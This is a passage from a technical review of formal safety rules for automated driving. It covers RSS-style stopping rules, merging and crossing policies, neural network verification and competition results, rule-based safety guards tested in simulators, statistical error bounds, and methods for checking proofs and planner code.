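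From these proofs, they derived a switching rule for the stop on the shoulder. The component assumes that the driving software will accelerate fully for two more cycles and checks whether the ego vehicle could still stop in time. It looks two cycles ahead because the driving software remains in control for the current one. With half-second cycles and the values used above, the ego vehicle would cover 21 metres, reach 22 m/s and then need another 60.5 metres to stop. The component therefore switches if the stopping place is less than 81.5 metres away, although 50 metres would be enough if braking began at once.

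### Three types of driving situation

Goal-aware RSS needs a new derivation for every manoeuvre. Bozga and Sifakis try to cover whole journeys with a small, fixed set of parts. They divide what a vehicle can encounter into three types of configuration:

- In a road configuration, there is no junction in view, and the vehicle only has to deal with what is ahead on its route.
- In a merging configuration, the vehicle's route joins a road or lane where other vehicles have priority.
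- In a crossing configuration, the route crosses a junction that other vehicles can enter.

Overtaking consists of two merges, one into the next lane and one back.

Each configuration has its own control policy. On an open road, the vehicle keeps enough distance to stop before the current position of the vehicle ahead. The policies for merging and crossing have two phases. In the caution phase, the vehicle approaches so that it can still stop at the sign or traffic light. When a clearance condition is met, it enters the progress phase and goes through as quickly as the vehicle ahead allows.

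The policies depend on free space, the stretch of road ahead that a vehicle may treat as its own. This space never extends beyond the obstacle the vehicle is following or, during the caution phase, beyond the sign. Speed limits shorten it further. The vehicle must always be able to stop within its free space, and no two free spaces may overlap.

### Merging onto a main road

For a merge, the clearance condition is

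Vt + D(V) ≤ d

The symbols stand for:

- V, the speed limit on the main road, which the policy takes as the speed of the arriving car;
- t, the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the merging point;
- D(V), the distance the arriving car needs to stop from speed V;
- d, the present distance of the arriving car from the merging point.

The arriving car must still have room to stop when the ego vehicle reaches the merging point. Bozga and Sifakis use example values of 2.5 m/s² for acceleration and 3.4 m/s² for braking. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a give-way sign 10 metres before the merging point, and the road ahead of it is clear. It needs 2.8 seconds to reach the merging point. On a main road with a limit of 50 km/h, the arriving car covers 39.3 metres in that time and then needs 28.4 metres to stop. It must therefore be at least 67.7 metres away when the ego vehicle sets off.

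If the ego vehicle is still rolling towards the sign at 5 m/s (18 km/h), it has to decide 3.7 metres before the sign, the last point from which it can stop there. It then needs only 1.9 seconds to reach the merging point.

| Speed limit on the main road | Required distance, waiting at the sign | Required distance, rolling at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 33.8 m | 25.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 67.7 m | 54.3 m |
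| 80 km/h | 135.5 m | 114.1 m |

These figures assume that the arriving driver brakes immediately. A driver who needs one second to react travels another 13.9 metres at 50 km/h, which raises the first figure in that row to 81.5 metres. An engineer can include this reaction distance by adding it to D(V), but has to know or assume its value for cars that the engineer did not build.

The policy considers only the vehicle ahead and at most one arriving vehicle from each joining road, so the calculation is tiny compared with searching all the joint states of the traffic.

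### From safe parts to a safe journey

The main theorem of Bozga and Sifakis is that if the traffic starts in a safe state, it stays safe for the whole journey, whatever the number of vehicles and the layout of the roads. The proof goes one time step at a time:

1. In a safe state, the free spaces of the vehicles do not overlap.
2. During the next step, every vehicle stays within its free space, so none of them collide.
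3. The state at the end of the step is safe again.

The third point is the difficult one, because a vehicle may have changed from one configuration to another. It must not enter the new one too fast to stop, and no other vehicle may suddenly appear in its free space. The proof rules this out with four conditions on the roads and vehicles:

- A stretch of ordinary road separates any two junctions or merging points, so that a vehicle never has two of them in view at once.
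- The area a vehicle can see never shrinks, and a vehicle at the entrance to a junction can see all of it.
- Speed limits are well separated and never rise on the approach to a junction.
- The time between decisions is short enough. If the lowest speed limit is 5 km/h and the braking rate 3.4 m/s², it may be at most 0.2 seconds.

The first condition means that every change between two kinds of policy passes through the road policy. This keeps the number of transitions small, but the condition doesn't hold on many city streets, for example where a side street comes 15 metres after a crossing. The second condition doesn't hold when fog suddenly thickens.

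The proof also relies on two more important assumptions: that every vehicle in the model, including those driven by people, follows these policies, and that perception is correct. A separate module supplies a map with the positions and speeds of all visible vehicles and the state of all signals. The proof assumes this map is accurate, so the theorem does not cover perception errors. For example, if the module places the arriving car 70 metres from the merging point when it is actually 60 metres away, the clearance condition appears to hold and the ego vehicle sets off. When the ego vehicle reaches the merging point, the arriving car may be only 20.7 metres away, although it needs 28.4 metres to stop.

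### Contracts between road users

Both methods rely on contracts that bind the ego vehicle as well as the other road users. Hasuo traces the contracts in RSS back to five informal principles:

- do not hit the car in front;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- give way to others instead of insisting on your own right of way;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

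For each scenario, somebody has to express the relevant principles mathematically. For example, they may define "recklessly" in terms of a minimum gap to the car behind. Hasuo can prove that the car-following rule prevents collisions, but he argues only informally that it respects the five principles, because the principles have no exact definition.

Bozga and Sifakis note that computing with general theories of contracts usually means solving complicated equations symbolically, and that these theories assume a fixed set of components. In traffic, the vehicles around a car change all the time. Bozga and Sifakis's three configurations avoid both problems, because each one needs only a simple inequality and applies to whichever vehicles are present.

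An algorithm can also compute contracts for a particular scenario. DeCastro, Liebenwein and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample‑Guided Safety Contracts for Autonomous Driving*, alternate between looking for collisions and ruling them out:

1. An optimisation program searches for a drive in which the ego vehicle collides with another car. Such a drive is a counterexample.
2. The algorithm treats the counterexample as an obstacle and computes the reachable set, which contains everything the ego vehicle can do while avoiding it.
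3. The algorithm derives a contract from this set and then searches for another collision.

For example, the first search might find a collision in which the ego vehicle changes lanes just as a faster car approaches from behind. The resulting contract would rule out this lane change but still let the ego vehicle stay in its lane or wait. The contract then serves as a requirement for synthesising the controller.

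This approach focuses on dangerous situations instead of examining every combination of positions and speeds. DeCastro and colleagues report that their contracts separated safe from unsafe behaviour in a scenario with several interacting cars. They also used the contracts to study how relaxing a traffic rule affects safety. Their guarantee depends on how accurately their probabilistic models predict other drivers' behaviour. The search also follows gradients, changing a drive in small steps towards a collision. Such searches can get stuck, so failing to find another collision is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

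### Missing parts and forbidden manoeuvres

A division into simpler scenarios may be incomplete. In the pull-over example, the ego vehicle could also overtake car 2 and merge in front of it, but the procedure has no branch for this. The rule therefore misses some situations in which the ego vehicle could reach the shoulder, but this does not make it less safe.

A gap in a fixed set of configurations is more serious, because the vehicle may then have no suitable policy. Bozga and Sifakis distinguish whether safe policies remain safe when combined from whether they are enough for every circumstance, and their theorem covers only the first question. To support their choice, they note that many researchers regard driving as a combination of separate skills, but they leave U-turns, parking and tests in simulation to future work. They also give a policy for changing lanes, but their proof lists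 safety conditions only for give-way signs, traffic lights and stop signs.

Splitting can also forbid behaviour that would be safe. The pull-over rule assumes only comfortable braking, so at 20 m/s it rules out a stopping place 40 metres away, even though a car braking at 6 m/s² would stop in 33.3 metres. The rule also requires the ego vehicle to match car 2's speed before it starts to change lanes, even if the gap is so large that a small difference in speed would be safe.

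The lane-change policy of Bozga and Sifakis is much more cautious. The car behind in the new lane must be able to stop before the ego vehicle's current position, and the ego vehicle must be able to stop before the current position of the car in front. On a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h and a braking rate of 3.4 m/s², each gap has to be 163 metres when the ego vehicle drives at the limit. If the policy allowed for the distance a car in front travels while braking hard, at 8 m/s², 94 metres would be enough, but few drivers in busy traffic leave even that much.

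Bozga and Sifakis want to avoid excessive caution, and cite stopping at a give-way sign on an empty road as bad driving. Their clearance condition lets a car roll past the sign if it can see far enough. But the theorem guarantees only safety, so the car may still get stuck. Suppose a hedge limits the view along a 50 km/h road to 60 metres, and the policy again assumes a car at the edge of the view. A vehicle that rolls up at 5 m/s needs to see 54.3 metres and can merge, but one that has stopped for traffic needs to see 67.7 metres, so it waits for ever unless the engineer adds a part for creeping forward.

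### When others do not keep their side

The RSS guarantee does not hold when a driver ignores the contract, so *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* separately assumes that everybody complies. The researchers defend this assumption by arguing that RSS rules are simple enough to serve as contracts and standards, and that a monitor can force an automated vehicle to obey them. For pedestrians, they assume only mild rules that law and custom enforce, such as not jumping onto a motorway.

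This reply is convincing for vehicles that have such a monitor, but a person driving an older car can still break the rules. Hasuo accepts that RSS will not eliminate accidents, but he thinks the contracts remain useful after a collision because they help identify who failed to comply.

The fallback of Eberhart and colleagues is better where it applies, because it keeps some protection when an assumption fails. But its last step is still the original RSS rule, which relies on an assumption about the brakes of the car ahead. The ego vehicle may also become unable to meet its own obligations under the contract, for instance when its brakes weaken. The 2026 system by Hoffmann and colleagues deals with that case.

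## Rules for vehicles with learned components

The theorem of Bozga and Sifakis relies on a perception module that supplies a correct map of the surroundings. In practice, neural networks handle much of the perception, and in some systems a single network turns sensor data directly into a driving path. These networks cause difficulties with both the model and the requirement that an algorithm uses to generate a rule.

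### No short equation and no definition of a pedestrian

For the stationary lorry, algebra turns a simple model of motion into a stopping distance. A neural network is also a formula, but a very long one. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results, plus a constant. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common type, then outputs max(0, z), where z is that sum. Training sets the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters. Even the small networks of ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, have 300 units and about 13,000 parameters each. Unlike a braking rate, these parameters have no physical meaning, and algebra cannot reduce the formula to a short rule.

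The requirement for a perception network is also a problem, because it would have to define in terms of pixels, the network's only input, which images show a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but each of these would also need a definition in pixels. *CAMUS* (2019) adds that any table of pixel values is technically an image, but few make sense as pictures, and nobody can describe which ones. *VERIFAI* (2019) calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

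Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to write as a formula without mentioning pixels. This solves the problem of stating the requirement, but a proof still has to account for the network between the camera and the brakes. Some researchers therefore include the network in the model and verify it, while others leave it unverified and check its commands against rules.

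### How a verifier splits a network into cases

A ReLU is active if its input z is zero or more, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the set of active units is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which a verifier can check easily.

Suppose a tiny network slows the car when it drifts from the middle of its lane. The input x is the drift in metres, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The network has two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and their sum is the braking rate in m/s². An engineer wants to prove that the rate never exceeds 1.5 m/s².

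A simple verifier calculates the range of each unit separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so as far as the verifier can tell, the sum might be 2. It therefore splits the problem on the first unit:

- If the unit is active, the car is in the middle or to the right. The second unit then outputs zero, and the sum is x, which is at most 1.
- If the unit is inactive, the car is to the left. The sum is then −x, which is also at most 1.

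The network satisfies the requirement in both cases, which completes the proof.

With n units that could each be active or inactive, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by calculating tighter bounds before they split. They bound each unit's output between two straight lines rather than within a fixed range. In the example, the upper lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which always add up to 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split. In larger networks the lines leave gaps, and the verifier splits until the bounds are tight enough or it finds a counterexample. This is a branch-and-bound search, like the one SMOF uses for safety strategies.

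### Why the problem is NP-complete

Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that, for networks with ReLUs, deciding whether any permitted input leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete. A verifier faces this problem when it has to show that no permitted input leads to a dangerous command. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast algorithm that decides in every case whether one exists.

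A solution is easy to check if it lists the active ReLUs, because the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. For the same reason, verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

To show that finding a solution is hard, Sälzer and Lange encode a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can test this condition by computing

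1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A fast method for verifying networks would therefore also quickly solve these puzzles, which are a standard example of an NP-complete problem. Verification remains hard even if the network has only one hidden layer and one output. Other researchers had already claimed the same result for general networks, but Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in the earlier proofs.

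### What verifiers can handle in 2026

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so competitions are a better guide to what is practical. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools, up from the eight reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The table shows some of the 2026 benchmarks.

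| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | What the tools have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice to aircraft satisfies given properties |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Slightly changing the pixels does not change the result |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | The same |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The estimated distance is about right |
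| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changing one or more pixels does not change the result |

The table shows which networks the tools attempted, but they did not necessarily solve every problem. A tool gets no points if it runs out of time, and the limit on ACAS Xu is 116 seconds.

The size of a network is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest in the table, but some of its tasks involve changing only one pixel. The transformers are tiny because their designers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another benchmark uses a version of the object detector YOLO in which a much smaller network replaces most of the original. It processes images of 52 × 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, whereas a full-HD colour camera delivers 6.2 million values per frame,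 more than 750 times as many.

Most of the image benchmarks test whether small changes to the pixels of a labelled picture could alter the network's result, which requires no definition of the object. For the transformers, each colour value may change by at most 1/255 of its range, which is hardly visible. A proof for one picture of a pedestrian therefore does not show that the network would recognise her in a different coat.

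In the benchmark with the car ahead, one network generates camera images from a chosen distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and another estimates the distance from the image. Since the correct distance is known, the requirement is easy to state. *CAMUS* proposes the same idea with a simulator. In both cases, the proof covers only the images that the generator or simulator can produce, and real roads may look different.

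The verifiers may also be wrong. In the competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. Some benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples to expose tools that falsely claim a proof. Because of rounding, two programs can also compute slightly different outputs for the same network. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. In 2026, only a counterexample that met the limits exactly could overturn another tool's proof.

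### When the network controls the vehicle

A network that controls a vehicle affects its own later inputs. If it brakes slightly late, the gap to the vehicle ahead is smaller at the next decision. A verifier therefore has to track the vehicle and the network together over many steps, and small errors in its bounds accumulate.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends branch and bound to this problem. Its program, CLIPPER, splits on whether units are active or inactive, and can also split the possible positions or speeds at an intermediate step. The paper compares CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, each with 2 to 12 state variables.

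CLIPPER solved ten of the 12 problems, more than any other tool. In four of these ten, the requirement was false, so solving them meant computing the states the system could reach. CLIPPER took half a second to prove the requirement over 50 steps for an adaptive cruise control with six state variables. Four of the other tools needed between 10 and 111 seconds, and one failed. No tool solved a quadrotor problem with 12 variables or a spacecraft docking problem with only four, so the number of variables alone does not determine the difficulty.

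The proofs cover only the calculated steps, not what happens between them. The controllers also receive the state of the system directly, so they don't have to find the car ahead in a camera image. Akinwande and colleagues write that the best current tools do not yet handle the networks and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also lists scalability as a current challenge, along with the limited range of properties engineers can express.

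### A guard with five rules

If the network is too large to verify, a guard can check its commands before they reach the vehicle, as the shields and filters in earlier sections do. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built for TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a network that drives in a simulator using camera, lidar and radar data. "Neuro-symbolic" means that the system combines a neural network with explicit rules. The researchers added the guard without retraining the network.

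The network sends the car two commands, one for throttle or brake and one for steering. Each of the five rules limits one of them.

| Rule | Physical model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the planned path | Stopping distance in the style of RSS | Blocks acceleration, then brakes |
| Speed limit | Current speed compared with an urban maximum | Reduces acceleration, then brakes gently |
| Red light | Braking distance to the stop line | Brakes to a stop |
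| Pedestrian | Braking distance, using the worst-case closing speed | Gives way early |
| Steering | Bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one | Narrows the steering range at higher speeds |

The guard then chooses the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed. For example, if the network proposes 60% throttle and a slight left turn, but the red-light rule requires at least 20% braking, the guard applies 20% braking and keeps the slight left turn. As in RSS, the limits on acceleration cannot conflict, because the guard applies the lowest limit.

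The obstacle rule considers only objects in a corridor around the network's planned path. If it checked everything in a fixed area ahead, the car would brake for parked vehicles at the kerb. When the network plans to drive round an obstacle, the corridor narrows so that the guard does not block the manoeuvre. The guard then depends more on the network's plan, so it offers less protection against a badly planned swerve.

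For a moving or stationary obstacle, the guard calculates the required distance using the RSS formula without the terms for acceleration during the delay. At 20 m/s, with a braking rate of 6 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the car needs 43.3 metres to stop before the lorry. If a detected obstacle briefly disappears from the sensor data, the guard keeps it in memory for a short time.

For a red light or a pedestrian, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop, √(2Bd), where B is the braking rate and d is the distance. It then limits the command in proportion to the difference between this speed and the car's actual speed. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the corrections as safe by construction, but the formula needs a margin. If B is 6 m/s², the highest safe speed at 33.3 metres from a stop line is 20 m/s. A car travelling at that speed must immediately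 start braking at 6 m/s², but because the difference is zero, the rule only forbids acceleration. The car stops in time only if it can brake harder than B or the distance includes a sufficient buffer.

Sideways acceleration grows with the square of the speed, so the steering rule cuts the permitted steering range to a quarter when the speed doubles. However, the range never shrinks below a fixed minimum, and at a high enough speed this minimum would allow more steering than is safe according to the physical model.

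### Results in the simulator

The researchers tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 short routes with rare hazards in the CARLA simulator. The routes form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and the other uses objects or arrangements absent from the network's training data. They ran each route three times.

The driving score measures progress along the route, with deductions for violations. The success rate is the percentage of routes completed without a failure. The harmonic mean combines the two and stays close to the lower one.

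| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Harmonic mean | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

On unfamiliar routes, the guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms. The guarded network also scored higher than BridgeDrive, the best unguarded network on the public leaderboard, whose harmonic mean was 78.3. On familiar routes, the guard slightly worsened results. On Bench2Drive, another set of simulated routes that mostly tests familiar situations, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

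Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and the share of routes on which it ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

The figures without the guard come from the public leaderboard, and the researchers did not repeat those drives. Differences between the two sets of runs may therefore explain part of the change. The numbers of collisions are also small. If the percentages refer to 300 drives, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9, vehicle collisions fell from 14 to 10, and successful drives rose from 212 to 244. The drop of four vehicle collisions could easily be chance, but the rise in successful drives is more convincing.

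### What a guard cannot repair

In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it. The guard stopped the car because the radar detected something solid, which the guard didn't need to identify. But most of the guard's information, including recognised objects, traffic lights and the planned path, comes from the network itself. If the network misses a red light, the red-light rule isn't triggered.

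Late detection is enough to cause a collision. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the network first detects the lorry at 40 metres. During the half-second delay the car covers 10 metres, which leaves 30 metres for braking at 6 m/s². It hits the lorry at

√(20² − 2 × 6 × 30) ≈ 6.3 m/s

or 23 km/h, even though the guard has followed its rule perfectly. The car needed 43.3 metres, so the detection came only 3.3 metres too late. The table shows other distances. The last column gives the highest speed at which the car could have stopped.

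| Distance at first detection | Impact speed from 20 m/s (72 km/h) | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | No collision | 74 km/h |
| 40 m | 23 km/h | 69 km/h |
| 30 m | 46 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 20 m | 60 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 10 m | 72 km/h | 30 km/h |

A guard also cannot plan a better route. In another test, the network steered into the oncoming lane. No permitted command would have continued the journey, so the guard kept the car stopped there until time ran out. The benchmark counts this as a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road a car stopped in the oncoming lane is in danger.

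### Contracts for perception errors

The last column of the table suggests how to write a rule that allows for an imperfect network. If the engineer knows that the network always detects a stationary vehicle at 40 metres or more, a speed limit of 69 km/h prevents the collision. This knowledge takes the form of a contract in which the perception system guarantees a maximum error under stated conditions, such as daylight and dry weather, and the rule relies on that guarantee.

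The contract can also limit errors in the measured distance. As with the stopping rule, an error of up to 2 metres adds 2 metres to the required distance.

For synthesis, the contract replaces the network, so instead of millions of parameters the model contains only the statement that the reported distance may lie anywhere within 2 metres of the true one. The algorithm looks for a rule that is safe for every value in this range. Fremont and colleagues describe this approach as computing a simplified but conservative substitute for the network, so that the controller can tolerate perception failures.

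The result is a guarantee for every drive on which the contract holds. But someone has to show that it holds, and proving this for all images would again require defining a vehicle in pixels. Tests can at least show which conditions the contract has to mention. Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet, a network that guides aircraft on the ground, to find its failures, and found that it performed poorly at certain times of day. They retrained it on the same number of images, spread more evenly over the day, and this failure disappeared.

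The vehicle should also detect when the conditions no longer apply. Seshia and colleagues propose that the design process produce assumptions the vehicle can check while it drives. If fog reduces visibility, for example, a monitor could lower the speed limit, bring the vehicle to a safe stop or call a human supervisor. Fremont and colleagues point out that such a monitor needs good models of the sensors and must not raise too many false alarms. It would also have difficulty detecting errors that leave no trace in the sensor data, such as the network mistaking a lorry for sky.

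### Statistical bounds

When nobody can prove a contract, an engineer can estimate from tests how often it fails, using the same calculation as for learned safe sets. For example, about 3,000 independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the network detects the lorry too late in at most one case in 1,000.

Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, bounds the size of the error. Suppose the engineer has measured the distance error for 99 lorries, and the largest was 2 metres. If the next lorry is like the others, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the largest error, so the probability that the new error exceeds 2 metres is at most 1%. This calculation works for any network because it uses only the measured errors.

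The bound applies to one new lorry at a time. Among the next 100 lorries, we should expect one error above 2 metres on average. A safety rule that uses the 2-metre bound can therefore fail occasionally even if its mathematics is correct, whereas a proven contract would allow no exceptions.

Both calculations assume that the cases are sufficiently independent and that the tests resemble the later drives. Consecutive video frames are not sufficiently independent, since 3,000 frames at 30 frames per second cover 100 seconds and may all show the same lorry. In Fail2Drive, the unguarded network's success rate fell from 93.3% to 70.7% when only the appearance and arrangement of the objects changed, so an engineer who had tested it only on familiar routes would have overestimated how well it would do on the others.

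### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Developers disagree about whether a vehicle needs separate rules. In an end-to-end system, one network learns the whole task, from sensor data to the path the car should follow. In a modular system, separate components handle perception, prediction, planning and control, which gives engineers clear places to insert and check rules.

Bozga and Sifakis favour the modular approach but acknowledge that errors can build up from one module to the next and that information can get lost between them. For example, a perception module may report a child at the kerb as a stationary pedestrian and leave out that she is looking at a ball in the road. An end-to-end network can in principle use such details, and it is simpler and cheaper to develop. But Bozga and Sifakis argue that end-to-end systems are less predictable, cannot explain their decisions and do not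 provide the necessary safety guarantees. They consider neither approach satisfactory at present.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues try to combine the two by leaving the end-to-end network intact and adding rules only at the end. They argue that engineers can trace every intervention to a particular rule, which helps in investigating accidents. A supporter of pure end-to-end driving could object that the rules still depend on a simplified list of objects and made the car perform worse on familiar routes. The researchers reply that the driving score treats a cautious stop too much like a collision. This criticism is fair, but a car that drives too slowly on 92% of routes would be a problem in real traffic, where other drivers have to react to it.

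The Fail2Drive leaderboard offers some evidence for each side. A rule-based driver that receives the exact positions of all objects from the simulator reached a harmonic mean of 94.6, far above the best guarded network at 80.6. This suggests that explicit rules work well when perception is perfect, although the benchmark's developers introduced this driver and may have adapted it to the hazards. PlanT 2.0, a learned driver that also receives exact information, reached only 64.8, so better perception alone does not make a learned driver safe. No real car has perfect information, and networks that work from sensor data face a harder task.

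The design Waymo described in 2025 and 2026 is a compromise in which an AI-based layer checks a learned driving model. A learned checker can account for many more hazards than five handwritten rules, but it brings back the original difficulty because someone has to establish how reliable the checker is.

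## Checking a generated set of rules before it is used

Someone has to show that a rule set is reliable, whether an algorithm derived it or a network learned it. Road testing alone takes too long. Krook estimates that a tactical planner, the software that decides when to change lanes or stop, would have to drive 255 million miles without an accident before anyone could be sufficiently certain of its safety. A proof can replace much of this driving, but Krook found that a safety argument based on proofs places formal requirements on the vehicle's other subsystems and its surroundings. A reviewer therefore starts with the proof, then examines the software, its behaviour in difficult situations, the assumptions behind the rules and the rules' effect on traffic.

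### Re-checking the arithmetic

KeYmaera X reduces a proof about a vehicle to many statements about real numbers and passes them to a separate arithmetic solver. If the solver returns a wrong answer, the proof may be wrong even if every other step is right.

*Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic* (2021) presents a solver for linear and quadratic formulas whose developers proved it correct with another proof program, Isabelle/HOL. When they compared it with existing, unverified solvers, they found errors in those solvers that had gone unnoticed for a long time. A reviewer can easily repeat one of their tests, which gives a solver a statement and its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so a solver that proves both or refutes both has made a mistake.

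The reviewer should also check the arithmetic with a second solver written by different developers. If the two solvers disagree, the reviewer should not accept the proof until someone finds out which one is wrong.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

A proof can also be free of errors and still provide no evidence that the rule is safe. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) wrote a faulty safety controller for a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle, then proved it safe with KeYmaera X.

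The controller intervenes only if full acceleration until the next decision would take the car past the obstacle. This condition leaves out the distance the car would then need to stop, which is the last term of the rule for the lorry. At 20 m/s, with a decision every half second, the controller would let the car accelerate until it was 10.25 metres from the lorry, instead of 47.0 metres.

The proof succeeds because the model sets a new position for the obstacle at every decision. The only restriction is that the car must still be able to stop in front of it, which seems reasonable because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right at the bumper. Suppose the car is standing 1 metre from the obstacle and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for one second. It is then 0.1 metres away and needs 0.54 metres to stop at 3 m/s². If the obstacle stayed where it was, it would violate the restriction,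 so the model moves it farther away and the car never hits it.

In another faulty model, the researchers assumed that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car farther than its braking distance before the next decision. Together with the restriction on the obstacle, this assumption prevents every collision, whatever the safety controller does. In the extreme case, assumptions contradict each other, so the model allows no drives and any rule passes the check.

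Confirming that at least one drive exists rules out a contradiction, but it does not reveal a controller that has nothing to do. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore derived two further checks:

- **Leave the obstacle in place.** In every state that the proof treats as safe, the model must allow the obstacle to stay where it is.
- **Remove the controller.** If the proof still succeeds without the controller, it provides no evidence about the controller.

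Each faulty model failed the check designed for it. The original proof relied on a weak invariant, that the car has not yet passed the obstacle. With a stronger invariant, that the car can still stop in time, the model with the moving obstacle passed the check but the proof failed, which exposed the faulty controller. A correct controller, which used the full formula, passed everything with the stronger invariant but failed with the weak one. A correct rule may therefore fail a check because the proof needs a better invariant.

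### Checking the software

A program may fail to follow its rules even when the rules are correct. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, by König, Heinzemann and colleagues, describes how Bosch, the Volkswagen software company CARIAD and the Italian research institute FBK looked for such errors in a planner for motorway driving during its development. They examined more than 1,000 lines of C++ code that decide when to move into a faster lane. Their tools translate the code into a model automatically, so checking a new version usually takes little manual work.

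In the model, the planner controls the ego vehicle on three straight lanes shared with other cars. Once per second, each other car may choose any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s² and may start or abort a lane change. The model excludes only situations in which the ego vehicle could not avoid a collision by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². The planner receives perfect information about the traffic.

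The model checker nuXmv then searches for a "blamable crash", in which the ego vehicle hits a car in front of it. It found two defects:

- **A hidden second car.** The planner considers only the nearest car ahead in each lane. In the counterexample, this car moves out of the lane and accelerates, while another car farther ahead brakes hard. The planner takes the road to be clearing and speeds up, and the cars collide.
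- **Two cars merging into one lane.** The planner checks the neighbouring lane but not the one beyond it. It decides to change lanes, signals for two seconds and then moves over without noticing that a car from the far lane is moving into the same space.

The team replayed both situations in a simulator with the complete driving software and confirmed the defects. They acknowledge that ordinary testing could have found them, but with considerably more effort. Because the real code is confidential, they published a simplified planner of about 100 lines with the same defects. After fixing the defects in it, they used nuXmv to prove that the simplified planner never causes a blamable crash in the model.

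The table shows average run times for the real planner. A bounded search covers only drives up to a certain length, so it can find a crash but cannot prove that none exists.

| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | About 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | About 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | About 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 5 | About 5 minutes | – |
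| 10 | 19.6 minutes | – |

The developers accept about two minutes for a check after each code change, four hours for a nightly check, and five days or more for a check before a release. Bounded searches fit easily into this schedule, but unbounded ones are less predictable. The figure for four cars comes from a single run, and the averages leave out runs that never finished, some of which ran for weeks. All the runs in the table were expected to end with a crash, so they do not show how long a proof would take once the real planner was free of defects.

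Adding more cars to the scenarios may not be necessary. Scenarios with more than two other cars revealed no new defects, and the highest estimates of the number needed for a straight three-lane motorway are around four or five.

A proof about the model applies to the real car only if the model includes everything that can happen on the road. König and colleagues deliberately made the modeled traffic rougher than real traffic. This can cause false alarms, which the developers can dismiss by replaying the situation in the simulator. The model still divides time into one-second steps and ignores sensor errors, and the team does not yet know what a proof would imply for the real vehicle. They also consider the method infeasible for most neural-network planners.

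### Testing where the decision changes

Simulation can reveal errors that the proof and the model missed, but only if the tests include the right situations. Most randomly chosen situations are easy. Almost any autopilot merges safely when the next car on the main road is 300 metres away and waits when it is 5 metres away. Mistakes are most likely in between, where the autopilot switches from waiting to going.

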